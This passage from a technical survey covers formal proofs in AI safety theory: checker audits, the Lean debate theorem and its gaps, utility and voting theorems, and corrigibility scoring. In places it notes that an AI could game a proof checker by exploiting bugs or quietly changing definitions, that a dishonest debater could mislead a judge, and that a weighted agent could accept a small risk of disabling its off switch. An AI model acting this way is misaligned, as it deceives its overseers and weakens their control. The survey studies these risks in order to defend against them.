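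AI systems are clearly capable of exploiting bugs in a checker. They helped find most of the bugs described above, and an OpenAI agent built two different exploits from the equality bug alone. But an AI has easier shortcuts, such as changing a definition, which no kernel can detect. For a short safety theorem, an hour reading the definitions is therefore probably more useful than an hour on a sixth checker. The extra checkers are still worth running, since they take minutes and need almost no human attention.

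### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

In the 2023 discussion of Baliuka's puzzle, Rute predicted that if anyone ever sent a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the community would work hard to check both the proof and the statement. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released one with 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, using four questions from the post Buzzard had published eight days before the release.

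The first was whether the formal statement was right. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis when Baliuka posed the puzzle, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Sutherland quotes the current version, which is two lines of code. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exceptions are the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics.

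Next, did the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and that they had obtained identical exports of the proof.

Community members wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib, to confirm that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a lookalike. The statements matched in both Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche. Sutherland also ruled out an altered library by comparing the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte.

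The last question was whether the proof itself was valid. Sutherland, who ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, had these results by 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, replaying the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
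| Lean4Lean | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files, five of them only after Sutherland raised its limit on computing steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined to give a verdict, because they didn't support one type in the proof |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running |

According to the joint statement, the official kernel, con-ron and several checkers from other contributors had also checked the export by the next day.

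Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault that let Trail of Bits produce a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Check marks in the editor would therefore have been weak evidence, so the checks on the export mattered. The export contained no code that could exploit the fault.

An AI wrote the proof, and Claude wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run the checks. But the verdict doesn't depend only on Claude's work, because nanoda and the official kernel are older programs by other authors, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. The export is about 62 gigabytes, and according to Sutherland's instructions, the full Comparator run needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.

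A typical AI safety proof is tiny by comparison, so its authors could run the same checkers in minutes on an ordinary computer.

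## A worked case: the debate theorem in Lean

In November 2023, Irving announced one such small proof, the Lean version of the debate theorem. It is the only known case of someone formalising an oversight protocol they helped design.

### Debate with limited players

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. If one side makes a false claim, the other can challenge a step in the argument for it, then a part of that step, until the dispute is about something the judge can check. In theory, this lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

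That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed "doubly-efficient" protocols, in which the honest debater and the judge have limited computing power, while the dishonest debater may have any amount. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. Because two raters may disagree, the oracle answers each question "yes" with some probability. The debaters argue about the result of a computation that queries the oracle.

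Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest. The oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw. A person could carry out the whole review but might have to make thousands of judgements. In the debate, the judge should need to make only a small number, however long the review is.

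### The Lipschitz condition and the theorem

Random answers give a dishonest debater an opening. If the computation has T steps, a debater could misstate the probability at each step by about 1/T, too little for anyone to notice, and the errors could add up to a different result. The theorem therefore requires that the computation not be too sensitive to small changes in the oracle. A computation M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

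sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here x ranges over inputs, z ranges over questions, and "sup" means the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). If no answer's probability changes by more than 1%, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by less than K%. A formal version has to either exclude O′ = O, as the word "other" does here, or use ≤. When O′ = O, both sides are 0, and 0 < 0 is false, so without one of these fixes no computation would qualify and the theorem would be vacuous.

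K depends heavily on how a task combines its judgements. Suppose raters judge whether each of 99 studies supports a conclusion, and a computation accepts only if every answer is yes. If raters are certain to say yes each time, K must be 99, because a small drop in all the probabilities lowers the chance of acceptance by almost 99 times as much. If the computation takes a majority vote instead, and each study has a 2/3 chance of a yes, K is only about 4.

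Theorem 6.2 of the paper is about a class of yes-or-no problems L. Suppose a K-Lipschitz computation decides L in T steps, with oracle questions of length l. "Decides" means that it outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when the right answer is no. Then there is a debate protocol with these properties:

- The honest debater needs time O(K² T log T).
- The judge needs time O(K² + l log T) and asks the oracle O(K²) questions.
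- If the right answer is yes, the judge accepts with probability at least 3/5 (completeness).
- If the right answer is no, the judge accepts with probability at most 2/5 (soundness).

The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. The number of questions doesn't depend on T, so a computation a thousand times longer needs no more human judgement.

Irving's announcement gave both completeness and soundness as 3/5. In reply to a question from Buzzard, Irving explained that these are probabilities of success and need only exceed 1/2. The two versions agree, since a judge who wrongly accepts at most 2/5 of the time is right at least 3/5 of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises the probability of success from 3/5 to 99%.

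### The protocol as coded

The Lean code has three players. Alice argues that the answer is yes, Bob argues that it is no, and Vera is the verifier, or judge. The central function in Irving's announcement covers one step of the computation. This simplified version omits the types and the bookkeeping for oracles, so it won't compile:

```lean
def step alice bob vera y := do
  let p ← alice y           -- Alice's probability that the next bit is 1
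  if ← bob y p then         -- Bob accepts it
    let x ← bernoulli p
    return .ok (y.cons x)
  else                      -- Bob objects
    return .error (← vera y p)
```

The list `y` holds the bits of the computation so far. Alice gives a probability `p` that the next bit is 1. If Bob accepts, `bernoulli p` draws a random bit that is 1 with probability `p`, the bit is added to the list, and the debate continues. If Bob objects, Vera samples the oracle, compares the result with `p` and decides the whole debate. `.error` only marks that the debate ended early. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

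In the caffeine review, Alice might say that a rater would find a study flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters check the study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. Bob can object only once, so he usually loses the debate if he objects to an accurate estimate.

### Why the honest player usually wins

The proof depends on three thresholds, all set by d, which is 150K rounded up. An honest Alice samples the oracle enough times to estimate each probability to within 1/(8d). An honest Bob makes his own estimates and objects if Alice's figure differs from his by 1/(2d) or more. Vera rules against Alice if Alice's figure differs from Vera's own sampled estimate by 1/(4d) or more.

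Suppose the right answer is yes and Alice is honest. If Bob objects, Alice's figure and Vera's sample are probably both within 1/(8d) of the truth, so they differ by less than 1/(4d) and Alice wins. This happens with probability above 49/50. If Bob doesn't object, the bits come out as if M had consulted a slightly different oracle, whose answers have the probabilities Alice gave. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the chance of a yes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. Allowing for unlucky samples, Alice wins with probability at least

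(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

a little more than 3/5.

Now suppose the right answer is no and Bob is honest. If Alice misstates a probability by 3/(4d) or more, Bob almost certainly objects and Vera almost certainly agrees. If the misstatement is below 3/(8d), Bob rarely objects, but the computation still behaves as if it had consulted a slightly different oracle. If Bob objects to a misstatement between those limits, Vera will probably uphold the objection. If he doesn't object, the misstatement is still small enough for the Lipschitz argument. Alice's chance of winning is at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5, where the last two terms allow for sampling errors.

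### How many judgements Vera needs

Vera takes 192 d² log 100 samples, where log is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, d is 150, so Vera takes 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, human judgements on one question. The number rises to 318 million for the majority vote over 99 studies, where K = 4, and to about 195 billion if all 99 answers have to be yes.

Nobody would run a debate this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make the constants small. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper version of the bound they use, would give Vera the same accuracy with a sixth of the samples, or 3.3 million for K = 1. Still, a protocol that needs only O(K²) questions can be far from practical. A judge who carried out the computation directly would need at most T judgements and would be right with probability above 2/3. With the paper's constants and K = 1, the debate therefore saves effort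 only if the computation has more than about 20 million steps.

The honest debaters need even more samples, but these don't have to come from people. In the training setup Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, a debater's question to the oracle represents its own prediction of a rater's answer, and only Vera's questions go to human raters. With K = 1, Alice has to predict the probability that a rater finds a study flawed to within 1/1,200. An honest Alice who said 75% when the true figure was 74% would probably lose if Bob objected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weakening this accuracy requirement as an open problem.

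### Choices in the formalisation

Counting a player's questions to the oracle works only if the player can't get answers any other way. If the code passed the oracle to Alice as an ordinary Lean function, her strategy could use its exact probabilities without asking anything. Irving instead defined a type called `Comp`, which represents computations as trees. Each node returns a result, makes a random choice, or names a question for the oracle and has one branch for "yes" and one for "no". The tree doesn't contain the oracle, so a strategy can learn about it only by asking, and the number of questions is the number of question nodes on the path taken. Each player has a copy of the oracle with its own label, so the proof can count Alice's, Bob's and Vera's questions separately.

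Cryptographers need something similar, because many of their proofs limit how often an attacker can query a function. *VCVio*, a Lean framework for such proofs, has its own representation of oracle computations. Someone starting a debate formalisation today might build on it.

Irving also wrote a new type, `Prob`, for probability distributions with finitely many possible outcomes. Expected values are then finite sums, so there is no need to prove repeatedly that an infinite sum or integral exists. Irving wasn't certain that this was the right decision, but it seems harmless here, since every bit has only two possible values. A dishonest Alice can't choose at random from infinitely many probabilities, but she would gain nothing by doing so, because against a fixed opponent some single choice does at least as well as any random mixture.

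The players also see only part of the debate. Alice's strategy depends on the bits so far but not on the probabilities she gave earlier. This restriction doesn't weaken the theorem either, because the honest Bob and Vera ignore those earlier probabilities.

### Where the Lean theorem and the paper differ

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description on Lean's package index, Reservoir, lists several differences from the paper. The most important is that the Lean version measures time only by the number of oracle questions, leaving out reading and any calculation between questions. The paper limits how much of the transcript Vera reads, but in the Lean version a question that takes a person a week to read counts the same as a one-line question. The theorem therefore supports the claim that Vera needs few judgements, but not that her work is quick. The omission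 matters less for the debaters, because the honest strategies only take samples and average them, which a reader can see takes little computation.

The Lean version has no bound on memory, but neither does Theorem 6.2 in the paper. Memory matters in a different theorem, about debates with a judge whose answers aren't random.

The Lipschitz conditions also differ slightly. In the paper, one K has to work for all inputs. In Lean, only the alternative oracle varies, so K can be small for an easy input even if it is large for a hard one. According to Reservoir, this makes the theorem slightly stronger.

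The source of the random bits also differs. In the paper, Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. The result is uniformly random if either player is honest and neither sees the other's number first. To keep each number hidden from the other player, the protocol requests it from a separate copy of each debater, a technique called cross-examination. In Lean, `bernoulli p` supplies the randomness and the players have no influence on it. The paper's argument for its coin flip is short and standard, but Lean has not checked it. `Prob` couldn't express the paper's version directly, since a random number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many possible values.

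The constants differ as well, and the paper's advice is "if unsure, trust the formalized constants".

The paper and the Lean code also use different models of computation. In the paper, M is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Some of its steps consult the oracle, and others are ordinary calculation, such as copying a bit. The Lean code replaces the Turing machine with a sequence of bits. The probability of each bit depends on the earlier bits, and every bit goes through the same `step`.

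This matters because the paper's protocol, as printed, fails on ordinary calculation. Suppose M writes a 0, copies it 10,000 times and outputs the last copy, so the right answer is no. M never consults the oracle, so it is K-Lipschitz for every positive K, including K = 1. Until a 1 appears, Alice says at each copy that the next bit will be 1 with probability 1/750, when the true probability is 0. If Bob objects, Vera rules for Alice, because Alice's error of 1/750 is below Vera's threshold of 1/600. If Bob never objects, a 1 almost certainly appears in one of the copies, and Alice then has it copied correctly to the end, so she wins with the wrong answer.

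The proof does not account for this because it treats every misstatement as a change to the oracle, which makes sense only for steps that consult the oracle. An easy repair is for the protocol to require Alice's figure to be exact at ordinary steps, which Vera can carry out herself. In the Lean model all bits have the same status, so the Lipschitz condition should cover errors in any of them. The copying example then needs K to be about 10,000, unless its author treats all the copying as part of a single step, so anyone applying the Lean theorem has to decide carefully what counts as a step.

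To check the formal statement, a reader needs the files that define probability, computations, Lipschitz oracles and the protocol, and `Debate/Correct.lean`, which contains the final theorems, but can skip the file of proof details. Irving wrote the code mainly to learn Lean 4, and Eric Wieser reviewed it. According to Reservoir's *debate* page, the code depends on Mathlib 4.8.0, which is more than two years old, so someone would probably have to update the code before running the newest checkers.

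### What the theorem leaves open

Neither version of the theorem proves that a real task is Lipschitz. K depends on the instructions as well as the judges, so the task's designer has some control over it. For example, a review that takes a majority vote over many studies is much safer than one that depends on every study. But K also depends on how the result would change under every possible alternative oracle, which nobody can measure directly for a long task in natural language.

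Even a small K gives no protection against systematic mistakes, because the theorem defines the right answer by the oracle. If 90% of raters would miss a certain statistical error, an honest Alice must report that 90% would find no flaw, and the debate will reproduce the mistake. The forum post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a protocol for judges who are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment, since many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers. This seems a serious difficulty, and a formal proof would not help with it.

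The theorem also guarantees only that a good honest strategy exists, not that training will find it. If Bob never learns to object, a dishonest Alice wins every debate. The experiments in *debate with self play best of n optimization* provide some encouraging early evidence. They generated several attempts for each debater and kept the best, as a stand-in for training that takes less compute. Accuracy improved on programming, puzzle and mathematics tasks, and longer debates were more resistant to tricks that fool the judge. However, choosing among attempts is a much weaker form of optimisation than full training, and the tasks had answers that researchers could check.

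### Later protocols

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice must write out the whole argument step by step. The debate would be shorter if Alice could break a claim into parts and discuss only one of them, but then a dishonest Alice could split an easy question into parts so hard that neither player can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues answered it with prover-estimator debate. Alice breaks up the claim, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. If neither player can locate a flaw, Bob wins. However, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one that doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Bob's guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's.

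*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both of those limits on Bob's guarantee. Suppose a conclusion is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice claims that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, at least about a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive are not, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie by picking one of them at random. If Alice claims that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim could change the result, and the protocol lets Bob win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

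The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each part of the argument a weight of zero or more, such that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight for the whole argument is ρ. Bob then picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is wrong, he picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, he catches a dishonest Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 parts per round, ρ = 4 and three rounds, the full argument has 970,299 final claims, but Bob can catch a lie with 99% probability in 293 debates, each with one human judgement. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that relies only on questions to the judge can do much better on the same argument. Unlike Theorem 6.2, their result assumes that the judge's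 answers aren't random.

Other researchers want to do without the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system convinces the judge if the result would survive a small fraction ε of wrong answers or if the oracle has a special algebraic structure. In the first case, one of their protocols needs only O(1/ε) questions. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because earlier work showed that no single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that any debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees.

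No Lean proof of these later protocols seems to be public. The single-prover ones would take the most work, since several of them depend on cryptography as well as complexity theory. The protocol by Li and colleagues looks like the best candidate, because the proof that Bob catches a dishonest Alice takes about a page and needs only finite sums and an induction on the number of rounds. Irving's `Prob` type would suit it, and using it would reveal a small omission. Bob's probabilities are the weights divided by their total, but all the weights are 0 if no set of errors could change the conclusion. Division by zero gives 0 in Lean, so the probabilities would add up to 0, and `Prob` requires a proof that they add up to 1. The Lean version would need a rule for that case, and any rule would do because Alice's claim must then be correct.

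## Decision theory, games and voting

The quantilizer bound and the debate theorem are recent results about AI, but much of the theory around them comes from economics. The central theorems of that theory are decades old, and some have had formal proofs since 2008. However, a 2025 Lean version of the best-known theorem includes a condition that excludes almost every agent the theorem is meant to cover.

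### The utility theorem

Work on AI safety often treats an agent as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification in the 1940s. Their theorem derives the utility function from the agent's preferences.

Take a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. Write p ≽ q if the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p, and p ~ q if it is indifferent. Let mix(p, r, α) be the lottery that plays p with probability α and r otherwise. The theorem has four conditions:

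- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- **Transitivity:** if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- **Continuity:** if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Independence:** p ≽ q exactly when mix(p, r, α) ≽ mix(q, r, α), for every lottery r and every α above 0.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, some utility function u gives each outcome a number such that p ≽ q exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, so any other function that works has the form a·u + b with a > 0.

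The proof assigns each outcome a utility by comparing it with the best and worst outcomes. Suppose an agent can finish a task, ask a person and lose a day, or cause an accident, and ranks these outcomes from best to worst in that order. Finishing gets utility 1 and the accident gets 0. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between finishing and an accident exactly as good as asking. If that gamble has a 0.9 chance of finishing, asking has utility 0.9.

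Suppose the agent has a plan with a 60% chance of finishing, a 30% chance of having to ask, and a 10% chance of an accident. Asking is equivalent, for this agent, to a gamble with a 0.9 chance of finishing and a 0.1 chance of an accident. By independence, replacing "ask" with that gamble makes no difference to the agent. The plan then has a 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 chance of finishing and a 0.13 chance of an accident. This is worse than the gamble equivalent to asking straight away, so the agent asks. The plan's expected utility is also 0.87, and the same replacement works for every lottery.

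Independence is the most disputed condition. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options include an 89% chance of $1 million. If both options instead give nothing in that 89% of cases, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. Independence rules out that switch. A formal proof can't settle whether a real agent, human or artificial, satisfies the condition.

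### The Isabelle proof and the Lean proof

The proof *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* has been in Isabelle's online archive since July 2018. Parsert and Kaliszyk report in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory* that it takes almost 2,400 lines and over 120 lemmas. They introduced each assumption only when a lemma needed it, and found that many lemmas did not need continuity. They stated the independence axiom with the third lottery added on the right of the mixture, so they had to prove a separate lemma for adding it on the left, a fact they say the literature never mentions.

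In the latest version, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) state the final theorem as an equivalence. For a finite, non-empty set of outcomes, preferences meet the four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them. People usually want the "only if" half, which says that the conditions imply a utility function. The other half is a good test of the definitions because it shows that every agent that maximises expected utility meets the conditions, so no condition is accidentally too strong.

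The Lean version comes from Jingyuan Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*. Li makes the conditions fields of a structure called `PrefRel`, so they are hypotheses rather than declared axioms. Independence has two fields, one for strict preference and one for indifference. Without the types and some proof arguments, they are:

```lean
independence : ∀ p q r α, 0 < α ∧ α ≤ 1 → p ≻ q → mix p r α ≻ mix q r α
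indep_indiff : ∀ p q r α, 0 < α ∧ α ≤ 1 → p ~ q → mix p r α ~ mix q r α
```

Li proves that, given completeness, these two fields imply the usual single statement of independence. The paper then presents the existence and uniqueness of a utility function as machine-checked theorems. For existence, the appendix follows the Lean code through the function's construction and outlines the last steps in prose.

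The problem is in the continuity field, simplified here in the same way:

```lean
continuity : ∀ p q r, p ≽ q → q ≽ r → p ≻ r →
  ∃ α β, (0 < α ∧ α < 1) ∧ (0 < β ∧ β < 1) ∧
    mix p r α ≻ q ∧ q ≻ mix p r β
```

The usual continuity condition applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r, but this field also allows ties, so q can be p itself. If p and q are both finishing the task and r is the accident, the field requires some gamble between finishing and the accident to be strictly better than finishing for certain. Independence rules this out, because it implies that mixing a lottery with a worse one makes it worse. The two conditions therefore contradict each other whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another.

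As printed, then, the existence theorem covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is still true, so Lean would not reject it, and its list of axioms would look normal. The problem is visible in the proof, which derives that the calibrating probability is below 1 for every outcome, although it must be exactly 1 for the best outcome. Li describes the new continuity condition as more precise than the classical one. A simple repair is to require p ≻ q and q ≻ r, and to treat ties separately by setting the probability to 1 or 0. The uniqueness argument doesn't use continuity, so it would need no change.

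Checking that something satisfies the hypotheses might not have caught the mistake, because total indifference satisfies them. Trying to prove the second half of the Isabelle theorem would have caught it, since an author could not prove that ordinary expected-utility agents meet this condition. Li's paper says that utility-based preferences satisfy all the axioms, but its printed proof covers only independence.

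### A structure for aligned AI

Li argues that the theorem gives AI alignment a rigorous foundation. The paper defines a structure, `AlignedAIPreferences`, which adds five fields to `PrefRel`. Three of them hold the human preferences, the AI's utility function, and a proof that this function represents the AI's preferences. The other two are supposed to make the AI aligned:

```lean
deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q,
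  (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
safetyConstraint : ∀ p x,
  isCatastrophic x → 0 < p x → ∃ q, pref q p
```

Li explains `safetyConstraint` as a requirement that the AI avoid catastrophe: if a lottery risks a catastrophic outcome, the AI must prefer some other lottery. But `pref q p` means only that q is at least as good as p, and q can be p itself. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so every agent satisfies `safetyConstraint`, including one that likes catastrophes best. Requiring strict preference would stop a lottery that risks catastrophe from being the agent's favourite, but the agent could still rank it above every safe option except the favourite.

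`deferencePrinciple` is reversed. According to the paper's appendix, the AI should favour p over q if people like p better than every lottery that they like less than q. The code swaps p and q in the bracketed condition. For a person with complete and transitive preferences, that condition holds exactly when the person finds q at least as good as p, and the AI must then find p at least as good as q.

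The structure includes the faulty continuity condition, so only an AI that is indifferent between everything fits it. If the condition were corrected, an AI whose utilities are exactly the negative of a rational person's would count as aligned.

The paper proves no theorem from this structure. It describes several other results, including one that links learned rewards to aligned behaviour, but does not include their statements or proofs. It declares its guarantee for reward learning, that a reward model fitted to consistent data has complete and transitive preferences, as an axiom instead of proving it.

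That axiom is false as printed. A `RewardModel` contains a utility function and a preference relation. The relation is based on the utility function only by default, and Lean lets anyone who builds a model override a default. Suppose a dataset has one comparison, p over q, and a model's relation contains only that comparison. The dataset is non-empty and consistent, and the model fits it, so the axiom implies that the relation is complete. But a complete relation would rank q at least as good as itself, and this one doesn't. This contradiction means that any file that uses the axiom could prove anything. If the relation were always computed from the utility function, its completeness and transitivity would follow from the ordering of the real numbers, and Li wouldn't need an axiom.

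There is a reasonable case for this kind of definition, despite these faults. Li argues that a structure makes a vague requirement precise. Anybody who wants to call a system aligned must supply a proof for each field, and Lean checks those proofs. Used this way, a structure is a specification, and it doesn't matter that no theorem follows from it yet. Li's structure for safe exploration includes a more useful field, which says that every action a policy might take meets a minimum safety level. Proving that a real system satisfies the fields is still the hard part. A first test for `AlignedAIPreferences` would be to prove that it excludes an agent that ranks catastrophe above everything else. Once continuity is repaired, attempting this proof would expose both faulty fields.

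### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The utility theorem is about one agent. Two other classic results limit the ways to combine several agents' preferences, whether those agents are voters ranking candidates or raters ranking an AI system's answers.

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. With at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, any such rule that meets two conditions has a dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the group always follows. The first condition, unanimity, is that if everyone ranks a above b, so does the group. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

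Majority voting on each pair satisfies both conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. With three voters who rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that choose a single winner. If at least three candidates can win, and no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences, then the same voter's favourite always wins. Plurality voting has no such dictator, so with three or more candidates a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABC, three rank them BAC and two rank them CBA. A wins with four votes. If the last two voters both claim to like B best, B wins with five, and they prefer B to A.

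Parsert and Kaliszyk list two formalisations of Arrow's theorem, one by Tobias Nipkow and one by Freek Wiedijk. Nipkow published his in Isabelle's archive in 2008. It also derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and his article about it discusses gaps in the published proofs. In 2021, Wesley Holliday, Chase Norman and Eric Pacuit built a framework for voting theory in Lean and used it to check properties of a particular voting method.

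A short argument by John Geanakoplos, whose proofs Nipkow formalised, shows how a written proof can skip a case. The claim is that if every voter ranks b either first or last, the group must too. If it doesn't, then the group ranks some a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some c. Now suppose every voter moves c above a. Since b is at one end of every ballot, nobody's comparison of a or c with b changes, so the group must still rank a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c. This contradicts unanimity, which requires the group to rank c above a because every voter now does.

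The argument assumes that a and c are different. If the group can declare ties, a single alternative tied with b could serve as both. This case is easy to handle with a third alternative d. The group ranks d either at least as high as b or at most as high as b, so d can replace a or c. A human reader fills this gap unconsciously or misses it, but a proof assistant requires the author to prove that a and c differ before using unanimity.

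### Game theory in and around Mathlib

lunatic at large complained that without game theory in Mathlib, even an AI that reasoned perfectly would leave a researcher with no framework for checking its proofs. Lean now has much more game theory, although the recent work is mostly in separate projects. Mathlib's own treatment of games has mainly concerned combinatorial ones such as Nim, where two players take turns and the question is who can force a win.

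EconCSLib is the broadest of the separate projects. Garg describes modules for preferences and utility, for games in which players choose at the same time or take turns, and for cooperative games. The library also covers auctions and matching markets, including a checked version of the Gale–Shapley algorithm for stable matching. Garg calls it early-stage, with uneven coverage.

*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) proves John Nash's theorem that every game with finitely many players and moves has a Nash equilibrium, provided that players may choose their moves at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The Lean proof uses a finite counting argument due to Herbert Scarf to find points that a continuous function barely moves, then takes a limit to get Brouwer's theorem, that some point doesn't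 move at all. Applying Brouwer's theorem to the space of all random strategies gives Nash's theorem.

The paper lists zero-sum games, games with turns and repeated games as next steps. Oversight theory would use these most, because a debate is a zero-sum game with turns. Irving's debate proof didn't need a library of games, since it works directly with the players' strategies, but without one every new protocol would have to define its game from scratch. For research on cooperation between programs that read each other's code, Duclaux and colleagues have written a separate Lean development that uses a library of mathematical logic instead.

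### Nayebi's theorems as a test

Formalizing two papers that Aran Nayebi prepared for a conference in January 2026 would be a good test of whether these libraries are ready for new safety theory. One is about how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement, and the other is about corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Neither paper seems to have a public formalization.

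The agreement paper extends a theorem that does have a machine-checked proof. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those updated probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

The proof is short. Let E be the event that is common knowledge. Each person's information divides E into separate cases. If the first person's probability for A is 0.7 in every case, then the probability of A given E is also 0.7, because it is an average of the probabilities in those cases. The same reasoning applies to the second person's probability, and since they share a prior, the two probabilities must be equal.

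According to Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group from Axiom Math have formalised the theorem in Lean. Axiom Math's code, *Agree to Disagree*, includes a version that people tidied by hand and a belief-based variant that the company's AI system, AxiomProver, proved.

Nayebi drops the assumption that agents share a prior and asks how many bits N agents must exchange to agree approximately, with high probability, on M objectives. In the worst case, the number grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε), where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with every human value is intractable and that designers should choose a small set of values.

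Formalizing this bound looks like a substantial project. Aumann's theorem in Lean supplies only part of what is needed, and an author would also have to define a communication protocol, count its bits and construct the hard case for every M, N and ε. An explicit inequality would be a better formal statement than "at least in proportion to", which leaves out a constant and the range of values for which the bound holds.

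Parts of the corrigibility paper look much easier. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The ordering is meant to prevent any gain on a lower score from making up for a loss on a higher one.

Strict priority of this kind violates the continuity condition of the utility theorem. Suppose an agent prefers finishing the task to doing nothing, and doing nothing to disabling its off switch. Continuity requires it to accept some small risk of disabling the switch in return for a high enough chance of finishing. An agent with strict priorities refuses any risk above zero, so no single utility function represents its preferences over lotteries.

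Nayebi's theorems instead use bounded scores and large gaps between their weights. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two scores each run from 0 to 1, with weight 1 on the switch score and 0.05 on the task score, and that disabling the switch lowers the switch score by at least 0.1. An agent then never gains from an action that is certain to disable the switch, because it loses at least 0.1 and gains at most 0.05. But an action with a 1% chance of disabling the switch might lose only 0.001 on average, and the agent would take it for a large enough gain on the task. Nayebi's safety scores mostly depend on the agent's next step rather than on predictions of distant effects, which should make such gambles rarer. A Lean version would have to state as a hypothesis exactly what makes the losses large enough.

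The single-step theorem is probably the best place to start, since its core is a comparison of bounded sums, as in the quantilizer bound. Reviewers should check how the scores are defined, because if the first score simply rewards deference, a theorem that the agent defers may contain little more than its hypotheses. The version with many steps, in which the agent also learns and plans imperfectly, is more informative but needs a formal model of a game where the human and the AI system observe different things.

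Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay corrigible forever, because such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem. Mathlib already contains a proof that the halting problem is undecidable, so most of the work of formalizing Nayebi's result in Lean would be defining an agent and what it means for one to stay corrigible.

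## Self-reference: Löb's theorem and agents that reason about proofs

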